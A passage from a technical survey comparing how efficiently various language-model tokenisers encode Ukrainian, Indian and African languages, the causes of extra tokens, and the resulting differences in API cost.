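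The higher figure, 3.605 tokens per word, is almost certainly right. The legal paper also reports 2.069 characters per token for Nova Pro, and multiplying the two gives about 7.5 characters per word, the same as for every other model in that paper. Using 2.850 would give 5.9 characters per word on the same documents. The ranking of models is stable across legal and news text only with the higher figure, which comes from the other paper. With 3.605, the six models that Ovcharov measured on both kinds of text rank identically. With 2.850, Nova Pro moves from fifth place to third on legal text and the correlation drops to 0.83.

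### The gap by tokeniser

The next table compares tokenisers instead of languages. The Ukrainian columns give tokens per word, measured by Dobrovolskyi on BrUK and by Ovcharov on SIB-200. The Hindi column gives token premiums on FLORES. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 premiums come from *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, and the rest come from Arimbur and colleagues. The last two columns are Somide's fertility ratios. A dash means the study gives no figure.

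| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Ukrainian, BrUK | Ukrainian, SIB-200 | Hindi | Amharic | Mean of 19 African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | about 200,000 | 1.75 | 2.16 | – | 3.05 | 2.46 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 262,000 | 1.84 | – | – | 2.47 | 2.38 |
| o200k (OpenAI) | 200,000 | 1.96 | 2.45 | 1.57 | 7.36 | 2.70 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 131,000 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 1.79 | 9.47 | 3.18 |
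| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | – | 2.01 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok (xAI) | 131,000 | 2.27 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 4.5 and 4.6 (Anthropic) | not public | 2.42 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 152,000 | 2.82 | 3.62 | 4.42 | – | 2.63 |
| cl100k (OpenAI) | 100,000 | 3.33 | – | 4.78 | 9.68 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 128,000 | – | 2.32 | 2.52 | 9.67 | 3.27 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 129,000 | – | 3.07 | 2.81 | 7.61 | 3.04 |
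| BLOOM | 251,000 | – | – | – | 6.37 | 2.59 |
| Aya Expanse (Cohere) | 255,000 | – | – | – | 8.06 | 3.00 |

Somide ranks the tokenisers by the last column and recommends Gemma 4 for anyone who works in a mix of African languages. That ranking depends largely on three languages: Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script, and N'Ko. For the 15 Latin-script languages other than Afrikaans, BLOOM has the lowest mean ratio at 1.77, followed by o200k at 1.79, Gemma 4 at 1.99 and Llama 4 at 2.00. A service in Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili would use fewer tokens on o200k than on Gemma 4, but a service in Amharic would use about three times as many on o200k as on Gemma 4.

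Somide also concludes that script matters more than the choice of tokeniser. This is true of N'Ko, where ten of the eleven tokenisers have ratios between 8.62 and 8.92 and only Qwen 3 has a lower one. But the choice matters a great deal for Amharic, where ratios range from 2.47 to 9.68. Qwen 3 also does fairly well on Amharic, with a ratio of 4.05 against 7.59 for Llama 3, although Somide writes that no other tokeniser comes near Gemma 4 and Llama 4 on Ethiopic.

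BLOOM and Aya Expanse are the two models in the table whose developers set out to serve many languages. Somide expected them to beat tokenisers built mainly for English, but Aya Expanse does barely better than DeepSeek V3. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that covers 46 languages, does very well in the languages its developers chose and poorly elsewhere. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that BLOOM takes a median of 21% fewer tokens than o200k over the 25 Indian languages, while Llama 3 takes 62% more. But none of the public tokenisers compared in the paper beat o200k on more than 84 of the 204 languages in FLORES, so by that count o200k is the strongest overall.

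Vocabulary size is a poor guide to which tokenisers need the fewest tokens for a language. Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 have vocabularies of nearly the same size, but on SIB-200 they take 2.32 and 3.07 tokens per Ukrainian word. Qwen 3 has a larger vocabulary than either and takes 3.62. Gemma 4, BLOOM and Aya Expanse all have more than 250,000 entries but do no better on N'Ko than cl100k, which has 100,000. The token count depends on how many vocabulary entries serve the language and how useful they are.

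Sarvam-1 has a vocabulary of only 68,096 entries, yet it has the lowest premium of all nine tokenisers on 17 of the 25 Indian languages. Part of that lead arises because it needs 17% more tokens than o200k for English, which lowers its premium for every other language. Measured against o200k's English count instead, Marathi still takes only 1.25 times as many tokens on Sarvam-1. But the small vocabulary has no room for other scripts, so Urdu takes 7.41 times as many tokens as English and Santali takes 11.78 times as many.

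Two published vocabulary sizes are wrong and would distort a comparison of vocabulary size with token counts. Ovcharov lists Mistral Large 3 with 32,000 entries, although it does better on Ukrainian than models with four times as many. Serval compared the official files and found that Mistral Large 3 uses Tekken, which has 131,072 entries, and gives the same token counts as Mistral Nemo on 15 corpora. The 32,000 figure probably comes from Mistral's older models. Dobrovolskyi lists Llama 4 with 128,000 entries, the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, but Somide and Ovcharov both give about 200,000.

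*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* instead contrasts commercial and open models. It found a fertility ratio for Bengali of 1.56 on o200k and about 4.5 on both Qwen 2.5 and a Mistral tokeniser, and attributes the gap to commercial providers having invested more in non-English languages. The result depends on which open models are chosen. Arimbur and colleagues measured Bengali at 1.95 on Mistral Nemo and 1.21 on Sarvam-30B, both of which are open models.

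### From one generation to the next

The move from cl100k to o200k brought the largest improvement on record for most languages. The median premium over the 25 Indian languages fell from 4.98 to 1.82, and Malayalam's fell from 8.94 to 1.95. Ukrainian fell 41%, from 3.33 tokens per word to 1.96. Latin-script African languages improved less because they were already tokenised more efficiently. Yoruba's fertility ratio, for example, fell from 2.55 to 1.85. The worst-tokenised languages did not improve, with N'Ko unchanged and Santali slightly worse.

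Meta's change from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 followed the same pattern. The vocabulary grew from 128,000 to about 200,000 entries, and Meta used ten times as much multilingual text in training. According to Somide, the mean ratio for the two Ethiopic-script languages fell from 9.26 to 3.24, while the Latin-script mean fell only from 2.22 to 2.00. The ratio for N'Ko again did not change. Ukrainian, which Llama 3 already handled well, fell from 2.32 to 2.16 tokens per word on SIB-200.

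A new model often keeps the old tokeniser, so a later release date is not evidence that a model tokenises a script more efficiently. Arimbur and colleagues compared the tokeniser files of DeepSeek's V3 and V4 models and found identical vocabularies and merges, with differences only in special tokens. Mistral's Large 3, Medium 3.5 and Small 4 all split text as Mistral Nemo did in 2024. Qwen 3 takes almost the same number of tokens for Hindi as Qwen 2.5, and Alibaba did not improve its tokenisation of Ukrainian until Qwen 3.5.

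Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokeniser that it said could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran the Opus 4.7 system prompt through Anthropic's token counting service and got 7,335 tokens, against 5,039 for Opus 4.6, or 1.46 times as many.

Serval measured the tokeniser that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share by sending 7,991 sentences to the same service and subtracting the message overhead. The French premium was 1.45, down from about 1.57 on the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese premium was 1.15. Both premiums look ordinary beside those of the other tokenisers, but the token totals are much higher. The English corpus took 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 on the other six tokenisers, and the French one took 122,000, compared with 71,000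 on Tekken. Claude splits French far more finely than its competitors do, but the premium still fell because it splits English more finely too. Anyone choosing between tokenisers therefore needs the token totals.

Serval tested Claude on French and Chinese only, so there is no Ukrainian, Hindi or Amharic figure for its tokeniser. As of early December 2026, a search found no published measurements in any language for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. In November, Arimbur and colleagues called o200k the tokeniser of OpenAI's current models, but the list they checked in OpenAI's software covers only GPT-4o to GPT-5. If GPT-6.2 still uses o200k, the o200k figures above apply to it too. Google's Gemini 2.0 had the same tokeniser as the open model Gemma 3, for which Serval measured a Hindi premium of 1.34. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 and Gemma 4 also share a tokeniser.

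## Finding out why a language is split into more tokens

A language can take extra tokens for at least five reasons. Its letters may need more bytes, its words may be long, or it may have had only a small share of the tokeniser's training text. The vocabulary may hold too few entries for its script, or the tokeniser may split the text in unhelpful places before merging begins. Ukrainian has two-byte letters, long inflected words and a modest share of the web, so we cannot separate these causes just by comparing it with English. We need experiments that change one cause and keep the others fixed.

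### Bytes per letter

Languages whose characters take more bytes tend to take more tokens. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Removable and Irreducible*, compared eight languages on FLORES and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between bytes per character and the token premium on cl100k. But three of the eight use Latin letters and five use Indian scripts, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between those two groups. Among the five Indian languages alone, the rank correlation calculated from the paper's figures is only 0.4. Kannada has the highest premium, although Telugu, Tamil and Bengali all use more bytes per character.

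Comparing tokenisers on the same text is a better test because the bytes stay the same. Telugu takes 8.29 times as many tokens as English on cl100k and 1.93 times as many on o200k.

Another method is to keep the language the same and change the script. In *The Script Tax*, Dixit and Dixit (2026) ran the same sentences in two scripts through the tokenisers of mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual models released in 2018 and 2019. One script took 6.73 to 6.85 tokens per word and the other 2.10 to 2.35. Word structure cannot explain this threefold gap, because the words and grammar are the same. However, the paper does not name the language or the scripts, and its automatic conversion between them is rough. Converting a text to the other script and back introduced about 31 character errors per 100 characters. These errors create non-words, which tokenisers split into more pieces, so they may account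 for part of the gap.

Changing the script also changes how much training text the tokeniser had, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of bytes from that of training share. Dobrovolskyi's comparison of five languages in Cyrillic and Latin spelling separates the two better. If bytes alone determined the token count, the Latin spelling would always take fewer tokens. On o200k it does for Moldovan, Azerbaijani and Serbian, but Ukrainian and Kazakh take fewer tokens in Cyrillic despite the extra bytes. All five languages fit the earlier pattern in which the script that dominates online takes fewer tokens, though Dobrovolskyi judged which script was dominant and did not measure it.

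### Share of the training text

Dobrovolskyi also varied the training share directly, with eleven BPE tokenisers of 100,000 entries each, trained on mixtures ranging from pure English to pure Ukrainian. The texts came from BrUK and Brown, trimmed to 821,000 words per language, with a fifth of each held back for testing. The table gives tokens per word on 5,000 held-back words in each language. The tokenisers encoded these words one at a time, so the figures are higher than they would be for running text.

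| Ukrainian share of training text | Ukrainian | English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.89 | 1.51 | 7.89 |
| 10% | 2.37 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| 30% | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 2.14 | 1.57 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| 60% | 2.09 | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| 70% | 2.06 | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.02 | 1.76 | 1.15 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.34 | 0.85 |
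| o200k, for comparison | 2.78 | 1.26 | 2.22 |

With no Ukrainian in the training text, every byte becomes a token, and the average test word takes 11.89 tokens. When 10% of the text is Ukrainian, the average falls to 2.37, already lower than with o200k. Raising the share to 100% only reduces it to 2.00. English tokenisation worsens only slightly until the training text contains no English.

At 100% the average Ukrainian token holds about six bytes, so two-byte letters don't prevent a low token count. The ratio of 0.85 in that row is less impressive than it looks, because that tokeniser was trained on no English text. English still averages 2.34 tokens per word there, presumably because Ukrainian texts contain some names and quotations in Latin script.

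The paper's main result is that the ratio falls from 2.22 on o200k to 1.30 on a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of both languages. This tokeniser had a limit of 200,000 entries but stopped at 158,184, probably because the small corpus had no more repeated pairs to merge. Ukrainian improved from 2.784 tokens per word to 2.049, but English got worse, from 1.256 to 1.582, which also lowers the ratio. With o200k's English figure, the new ratio would be 2.049 / 1.256 = 1.63, so about a third of the fall comes from splitting English into more tokens.

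The sweep suggests that English got worse mostly because the training corpus was tiny. Even the tokeniser trained on English alone needs 1.51 tokens per word, and giving Ukrainian an equal share raises that only to 1.60. A larger corpus would probably improve both languages. The test also favours the new tokenisers, because the test words come from the same two collections as the training text, and because the new tokenisers cover only two languages while o200k has to cover dozens of languages and computer code. Dobrovolskyi did not train a language model on any of the new tokenisers, so the experiment gives no evidence about the quality of a model's answers.

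Indian languages also take far fewer tokens once a tokeniser's training text includes them. *BHARATI* (2026), a paper on tokenisers for classical Indian languages, describes three versions of one tokeniser. The second was trained without any Telugu, Kannada or Malayalam text and split those languages into bytes, using 20.5 tokens per word for Malayalam. Adding text in those three languages cut the mean across all seven languages from about 10.6 tokens per word to 1.90.

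These experiments show that having a small share of the training text can cause a language to be heavily split. Whether this explains the token count on a particular commercial tokeniser depends on its training mixture, which companies rarely publish. Ovcharov uses the size of public web collections as a substitute for that mixture and attributes Ukrainian's high fertility to a shortage of text.

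| | Ukrainian | Polish | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 (gigabytes) | 196 | 473 | 235 | 3,615 |
| OSCAR 23.01 (billion words) | 3.2 | 18.1 | 9.7 | 78.0 |
| CulturaX (billion tokens) | 38.2 | 117.3 | 56.9 | 737.2 |
| Mean fertility, six tokenisers | 2.66 | 2.25 | 2.28 | – |

The amount of text in a language does not predict its fertility well. Polish has 2.4 to 5.7 times as much text as Ukrainian, and Russian has 18 to 24 times as much. But Czech has only 1.2 times as much as Ukrainian in mC4, and its fertility is nearly the same as that of Polish. Slovenian, with about two million speakers and far less text online than Ukrainian, also has an average fertility of 2.28. It uses Latin letters, so it can reuse pieces that the tokeniser learned from larger languages. A shortage of text is plausibly part of why Ukrainian is split into more tokens, but Ovcharov did not test this.

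Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, found a way to estimate the real mixture from a tokeniser's published list of merges. BPE always joins the most frequent pair, so each merge on the list rules out some mixtures. In the toy corpus of 23 words, the third merge joined a and l, which occurred together five times. A reader of the merge list who knows that count can conclude that no pair inside "також" occurred more than five times. In general, for every merge t and every rival pair p,

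Σ αᵢ cᵢ(mₜ) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of language i, mₜ is the pair that BPE joined at step t, and cᵢ(p) is how often pair p occurs in a standard-sized sample of language i after the earlier merges are applied. The method collects these inequalities for up to 30,000 merges and looks for the shares that violate them least.

For tokenisers trained on known mixtures of ten languages, estimates of each language's share of the training text were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. The error rose to about 1.7 points when the samples came from Wikipedia and the training text from the wider web. Outsiders do not have the text a company used, so their estimates of small shares in commercial tokenisers are uncertain.

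By this method, cl100k's training text was 62.6% code and 3.2% non-English, while o200k's was 39.0% non-English. Russian made up 2.8% of o200k's text. Ukrainian is not among its eight most common non-English languages, the last of which is Hindi at 1.4%, so its share is probably below 1.4%. The lowest non-zero share of Ukrainian in Dobrovolskyi's sweep was 10%. Unsurprisingly, a small tokeniser with a much larger share of Ukrainian in its training text did better than o200k.

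Inferring a language's share of the training text from its token count is much less reliable. Hayase and colleagues found that languages a tokeniser encoded equally well could differ as much as tenfold in that share.

### Vocabulary entries for the script

Training text affects the token count through the vocabulary, so a tokeniser with more entries in a script might split that script into fewer tokens. Dobrovolskyi compared the number of Cyrillic entries in seven tokenisers with their Ukrainian–English fertility ratios. The rank correlation was −0.536, which is in the expected direction but not significant with seven tokenisers (p = 0.215). It weakens to −0.26 without cl100k, the oldest of the seven.

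The individual figures are odd. Mistral Small has 748 Cyrillic entries and takes 2.01 tokens per Ukrainian word, while cl100k has 729 and takes 3.33. Llama 4 takes the fewest tokens but has only 1,439 entries, about a tenth of o200k's 14,208. Dobrovolskyi does not explain this, and the Llama 4 count may be wrong. The table below shows how Ovcharov found that Llama 4 splits two Ukrainian legal terms. The pieces include "pryyem" and "nyctva", which are long and fairly specialised. A list of 1,439 entries that also had to cover single letters and the most common Russian and Bulgarian words would hardly have room for them.

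| Tokeniser | підприємництва ("of entrepreneurship") | Tokens | відповідальність ("responsibility") | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | pid · pryyem · nyctva | 3 | vid · povid · al · nist | 4 |
| Gemma 2 | pid · pryyem · nyctva | 3 | vid · povi · dal · nist | 4 |
| Llama 4 | pid · pryyem · nyctva | 3 | vid · pov · i · dal · nist | 5 |
| o200k | p · id · pryyem · nyc · tva | 5 | vid · pov · id · al · nist | 5 |
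| DeepSeek V3 | p · id · pry · ye · m · nyc · t · va | 8 | v · id · pov · i · da · l · ni · st | 8 |
| Qwen 3 | p · i · d · pry · ye · m · nyc · t · va | 9 | v · i · d · pov · i · d · aln · i · st | 9 |

The pieces are transliterated into Latin script. Qwen 3 splits even the prefixes "vid" and "pid", which begin many Ukrainian words, into more than one token. The average across twelve such terms ranged from 3.5 tokens on Llama 4 to 6.6 on Qwen 3.

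Ovcharov's conclusion that efficient tokenisers cut words between their meaningful parts is only partly true even here, since Gemma 2 cuts through the stem "povid". Arimbur and colleagues found that token boundaries match these parts poorly on every tokeniser they tested for Indian languages, including those with the lowest premiums. A tokeniser can save tokens just by having longer pieces, wherever they begin and end.

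Comparing Llama 3's tokeniser with cl100k is more controlled than counting vocabulary entries across unrelated tokenisers. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta kept all 100,000 cl100k merges and added 27,744 of its own, learned from text that was 48.5% non-English. The first fifty additions include і + д, і + в and ц + і, which most likely come from Ukrainian, since Russian does not use the letter і. The added merges also greatly reduced the number of tokens Nepali needs. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports that Nepali takes 6.98 tokens per word on cl100k and 3.76 on Llama 3, while English takes 1.24 on both.

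Reallocating vocabulary entries can also help, without making the vocabulary larger. Mistral's Tekken and *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* both have about 131,000 entries, but Odia takes 18.18 tokens per word on Tekken and 4.13 on BrahmicTokenizer, whose designers reserved part of its vocabulary for Indian scripts.

### Cuts before merging

More training text and more vocabulary entries sometimes make no difference. Regmi and colleagues were building a tokeniser for English and Nepali that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They twice increased the share of Nepali in the training text, but the pre-tokenisation rule kept the figure from changing.

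GPT-2's rule for splitting text, which many later tokenisers copied, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali uses Devanagari, where a vowel after a consonant is usually written as a sign attached to that consonant. Unicode classes these signs as marks, not letters, so the rule ends the word at each one. नेपाली ("Nepali") has three consonants and three vowel signs, so the rule cuts it into six chunks. Merges can't cross chunk boundaries, so the word takes at least six tokens, whatever the vocabulary. The number of chunks in any text is a lower limit on its number of tokens, and counting chunks doesn't require training a tokeniser.

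Regmi and colleagues tested this by training pairs of tokenisers that differed only in whether the rule treated marks as part of a word. Each tokeniser had 65,536 entries and was trained on 2,000 MB of text, half of it English. The table gives tokens per word on FLORES.

| Language | Lower limit, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
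| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

With the old rule, every tokeniser ended within 2.2% of its lower limit. Raising the Nepali share from 5% to 95% changed Nepali fertility by 1.7% with the old rule and by 33.9% with the corrected one. If a language's token count barely changes when its share rises sharply, something other than a shortage of text is keeping the count high. The correction increased the English token count by 1.6 to 2.4%, because some merges that had gone to English now went to words in the other language.

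The problem affected all 17 languages in the study whose scripts write vowels as attached marks. The old rule produced 1.47 times as many chunks as the corrected one for Tibetan and 9.02 times as many for Thai. The two rules gave the same chunks for Latin, Cyrillic, Chinese and Korean text. Ordinary Arabic and Hebrew prose is almost unaffected because it omits most vowel marks, but the old rule produced about six times as many chunks for a fully marked sample sentence in each language.

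This cause is therefore nearly absent in Ukrainian. The one small exception is the apostrophe, which the usual rules treat as punctuation. A tokeniser that uses these rules cannot make "п'ять" ("five") a single token, however much Ukrainian it is trained on.

The lower limit depends on the exact rule. Regmi and colleagues class Llama 3's rule as letters-only, but Llama 3 takes 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, below the 4.67 in the table. Its rule lets one non-letter character join the letters after it, so it makes fewer cuts than GPT-2's. A rule that correctly keeps marks inside words does not guarantee a low token count. DeepSeek V3 has such a rule and still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text.

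### What remains with equal training data

In Regmi and colleagues' last column, each language has a correct rule, half the training text and the same vocabulary size, yet Malayalam takes 2.11 tokens per word and Hindi takes 1.32. Malayalam has longer words, so part of this gap would disappear if we compared total token counts instead. Arnett and colleagues compared totals for 97 languages. They trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on a single language, using 300 MB of text per language and vocabularies of 16,384 to 114,688 entries, with a wider range for some later tests. They then counted the tokens in the FLORES translations.

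Token totals varied widely between languages even with single-language tokenisers, where no other language competes for vocabulary entries. This suggests that training share is not the only cause. The variation appeared at every vocabulary size and with both BPE and unigram tokenisers, although BPE used somewhat fewer tokens overall. Giving more training text to languages that need more bytes per sentence had no detectable effect.

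The researchers then looked for properties that predict the totals, using the BPE tokenisers with 65,536 entries. The best predictor was the overlap between the tokens in the training text and those in FLORES, which explained 24% of the variation between languages. The average length of the tokens used on FLORES explained 17%, but this is close to restating the token count, since longer tokens mean fewer of them. The proportion of spaces in the text explained 16%, and all three properties together explained 30%.

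A correlation of this kind may not reflect a cause, so Arnett and colleagues intervened on each property in turn.

To test the effect of this overlap, they retrained tokenisers for seven languages with very high totals, including Khmer, Burmese, Japanese and Maltese. They used translations matched with English as the new training text, to remove differences in subject matter. Token totals fell by about 1%. The researchers conclude that the training data do not explain the gaps, but the test is weak because the new text did not significantly increase the overlap with FLORES (p = 0.119), the property it was meant to change.

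Enlarging the vocabulary lowered the totals for every language without narrowing the differences between them. Choosing a separate size for each language did narrow them. For each language the researchers fitted a curve of the form

N = a × V^(−b)

where N is the token total, V the vocabulary size, and a and b are constants for that language. Solving it for a target total N* gives the size that the language needs, V* = (a / N*)^(1/b). Tokenisers of these sizes had only 15% of the variance in token totals that tokenisers of one common size had. That is partly true by construction, since the researchers chose each size to hit the same target. The useful finding is that the sizes differ, so an equal number of entries per language does not produce equal token counts.

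The remaining intervention used superword tokenisers to remove the usual minimum of one token per word, which raises token counts more in languages that use more words for the same sentence. These tokenisers allow merges across spaces, so a common phrase such as "of the" can become one token. At every vocabulary size tested, they produced fewer tokens on average than ordinary BPE and smaller differences between languages. The proportion of spaces still predicted token totals at all sizes but one, so the change reduced the effect of spaces without removing it.

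Even after these changes, a language's token total depended on the length of its translations and its bytes per character. This is compatible with Dobrovolskyi's result that two-byte letters set no lower limit on token count, because longer byte sequences still use up more merges. All of these results come from FLORES and fairly small training sets, and Arnett and colleagues did not train language models with the tokenisers.

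The remaining gap for Ukrainian appears to be small. Dobrovolskyi's equal mixture gives a fertility ratio of 1.32 at 100,000 entries. If Ukrainian translations have 85 words for every 100 in English, as assumed earlier, the token premium is about 1.1.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried to measure how much of the premium is avoidable for five Indian languages. They trained a small tokeniser for each language on about a thousand sentences and compared the premiums with those on cl100k. The small tokenisers reduced the excess over English by a median of 64%. This figure has the same flaw as Dobrovolskyi's headline ratio. The baseline for the small tokenisers is an equally small English tokeniser, whose vocabulary of 2,000 to 3,000 entries splits English more finely than cl100k does, and this lowers the premium. On the other hand, a thousand sentences is very little training text. For Telugu, the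 small tokeniser removed 74% of the excess, while o200k removes 87%.

The same paper checked whether the translations contain more information than the English text. The researchers replaced every written character with a number, so that bytes per letter would not matter, and then compressed each text with a general-purpose program. The compressed Indian translations were 2 to 6% larger than the compressed English, far too little to explain premiums of 5 to 9. The German translation was 15% larger, so the method is only approximate.

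### An order of checks

For a language that seems to take too many tokens, the cheapest checks come first.

1. Run the same parallel text through several tokenisers. If one of them takes far fewer tokens, the script and the grammar are not the main cause.
2. Count the tokens that hold only part of a character. The usual warning sign, the rate of "unknown" tokens, does not help, because a tokeniser that can fall back on bytes never produces one. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) found a rate of 0.0% for the small model TinyLlama on Odia, where 93.6% of its tokens carried no word content.
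3. Apply the tokeniser's own pre-tokenisation rule and count the chunks per word. If that number is close to the tokens per word, more text or a larger vocabulary will not help until the rule changes.
4. If the merge list is public, estimate the language's share of the training text with Hayase and colleagues' method. Otherwise, train a few small tokenisers with different shares of the language and see whether the count falls.
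5. Train one tokeniser on the language and one on English, with equal amounts of text and equal vocabulary sizes, and compare token totals on parallel text. Any premium that remains comes from the language and its spelling, and reducing it takes extra vocabulary entries or merges across spaces.

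## Converting extra tokens into price, delay and lost context

Providers charge one price for the tokens a user sends and a higher one for the tokens the model writes. For a service that handles Q queries, the bill is

bill = Q × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Multiplying a word count by fertility gives the token count. Somide used this formula to compare the yearly cost of running a chat assistant in English and in African languages. The assistant answers one million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

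English takes 1.22 tokens per word on o200k, so a query with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output uses 1,220 tokens in each direction. The input costs $0.00305 and the output $0.0122, so twelve million such queries a year cost about $183,000. Amharic takes 8.97 tokens per word, which raises the cost of a query to $0.112 and the yearly bill to about $1.35 million.

This comparison holds the number of words constant. With about 785 Amharic words for every 1,000 English ones, the Amharic bill is $1.06 million, or 5.8 times the English bill rather than 7.4 times. Somide also attributes the prices to GPT-5, but they are those of the older GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues list GPT-5 at $1.25 and $10.

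The next table repeats the calculation for the same content in three languages, assuming 1,000 words of English, 850 of Ukrainian and 785 of Amharic for both input and output. The Ukrainian costs use Ovcharov's fertilities (tokens per word) on SIB-200.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | English, per year | Ukrainian, per year | Amharic, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $183,000 | $312,000 | $1,056,000 |
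| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $176,000 | $300,000 | $1,014,000 |
| deepseek-flash | $0.30 / $1.20 | $22,200 | $47,000 | $132,000 |
| Gemma 4 | $0.39 / $0.97 | $20,100 | – | $38,900 |
| Llama 4 | $0.11 / $0.34 | $6,600 | $9,900 | $15,900 |

Arimbur and colleagues collected the GPT-4o and DeepSeek prices on 5 November 2026. DeepSeek halves its price outside peak hours. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 in late September, before GPT-6.2 came out. The GPT-6 Sol row assumes that GPT-6 still uses o200k, which is unconfirmed. The Gemma and Llama prices are Somide's June prices.

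Amharic costs 27 times less on Gemma 4 than on GPT-4o because Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens and each token costs about a ninth as much. Somide puts the price difference at 6.4 times, but compares only input prices. Gemma 4 splits N'Ko almost as finely as o200k does, so nearly all the saving for N'Ko comes from the lower price per token.

### The cheapest model depends on the language

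Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of a smaller service, a support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. They assumed that an English chat uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens, then multiplied the English cost by each language's token premium, which avoids the word-count problem. The table gives their estimates in thousands of rupees a month, at 94.4 rupees to the dollar.

| Model | English | Hindi | Marathi | Odia |
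|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 89.1 | 102.8 | 283.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4 | 14.9 | 17.1 | 47.3 |
| deepseek-flash | 6.8 | 19.1 | 20.4 | 37.9 |
| Sarvam 105B | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

deepseek-flash is cheaper than GPT-5 mini in English but more expensive in Hindi and Marathi, because DeepSeek's tokeniser splits Devanagari into many more tokens. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, it is cheaper in all four languages. Price differences between models are larger than most of the differences between languages. Marathi on Sarvam 105B costs less than a tenth as much as English on GPT-4o, assuming that Sarvam's paid service uses the same tokeniser as its open model. The table covers only price, and the four models don't give equally good answers.

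Comparing per-token prices can be misleading even for English, because Claude's newest tokeniser splits English text into more tokens than competitors' tokenisers do. Serval therefore recommends comparing prices per document.

### When the ratio between languages changes

A chat's price rises by the full token premium only if all its tokens are in the user's language. Many services put a fixed set of English instructions in front of each message. In the support bot example, a Marathi chat on GPT-4o costs 82% more than an English one. Adding 1,000 tokens of English instructions to both would reduce the difference to 58%.

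The dollar gap between languages widens as a conversation gets longer. Many assistants send the whole conversation back to the model at each turn, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Serval simulated a conversation in which each turn adds text that takes 5,000 tokens in English and 1.41 times as many in French. At $2 per million input tokens, French costs $0.23 more than English after 10 turns and $0.86 more after 20, though it remains 1.41 times as expensive throughout.

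The price ratio between languages changes when a provider charges more for long inputs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for inputs of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. In Serval's simulation, the French conversation crosses this threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as an English one, and the cumulative surcharge climbs from 41% to 112%, then falls to 51% by turn 80. The simulation leaves out caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal price for cached input.

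### Falling prices and exchange rates

A cut in token prices reduces the bill in every language by the same proportion. OpenAI charges half as much for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If both models use o200k, the yearly bill in the worked example falls from $351,000 to $176,000 in English and from $2.03 million to $1.01 million in Amharic. The difference in dollars halves, but Amharic still costs 5.8 times as much as English, and only a change of tokeniser alters that ratio.

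Exchange rates matter because most providers charge in dollars. Somide reports that the dollar rose from 900 to about 1,360 Nigerian naira between January 2024 and June 2026. This makes the same service 51% more expensive in naira, although Somide describes it as a depreciation of about 70%. The ratio between the prices of English and Yoruba services in Nigeria stays the same, but the gap in naira grows. Somide's Yoruba assistant costs $156,000 a year more than the English one, which was 140 million naira at the old rate and is 212 million at the new one. Halving the dollar price would more than offset the change in the exchange rate, leaving the bill in naira about a quarter lower.

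### The first comparison of API prices

Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, were the first to compare the cost of commercial models across as many as 22 languages. They counted tokens on FLORES with ChatGPT's tokeniser, then ran ChatGPT and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, on five benchmarks covering logical inference, fact-checking, question answering and two kinds of news summarisation. Each task had up to 500 test items, with instructions in English.

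Some languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens for the same content. On one summarisation benchmark, the researchers spent up to four times as much on Telugu and Amharic as on English.

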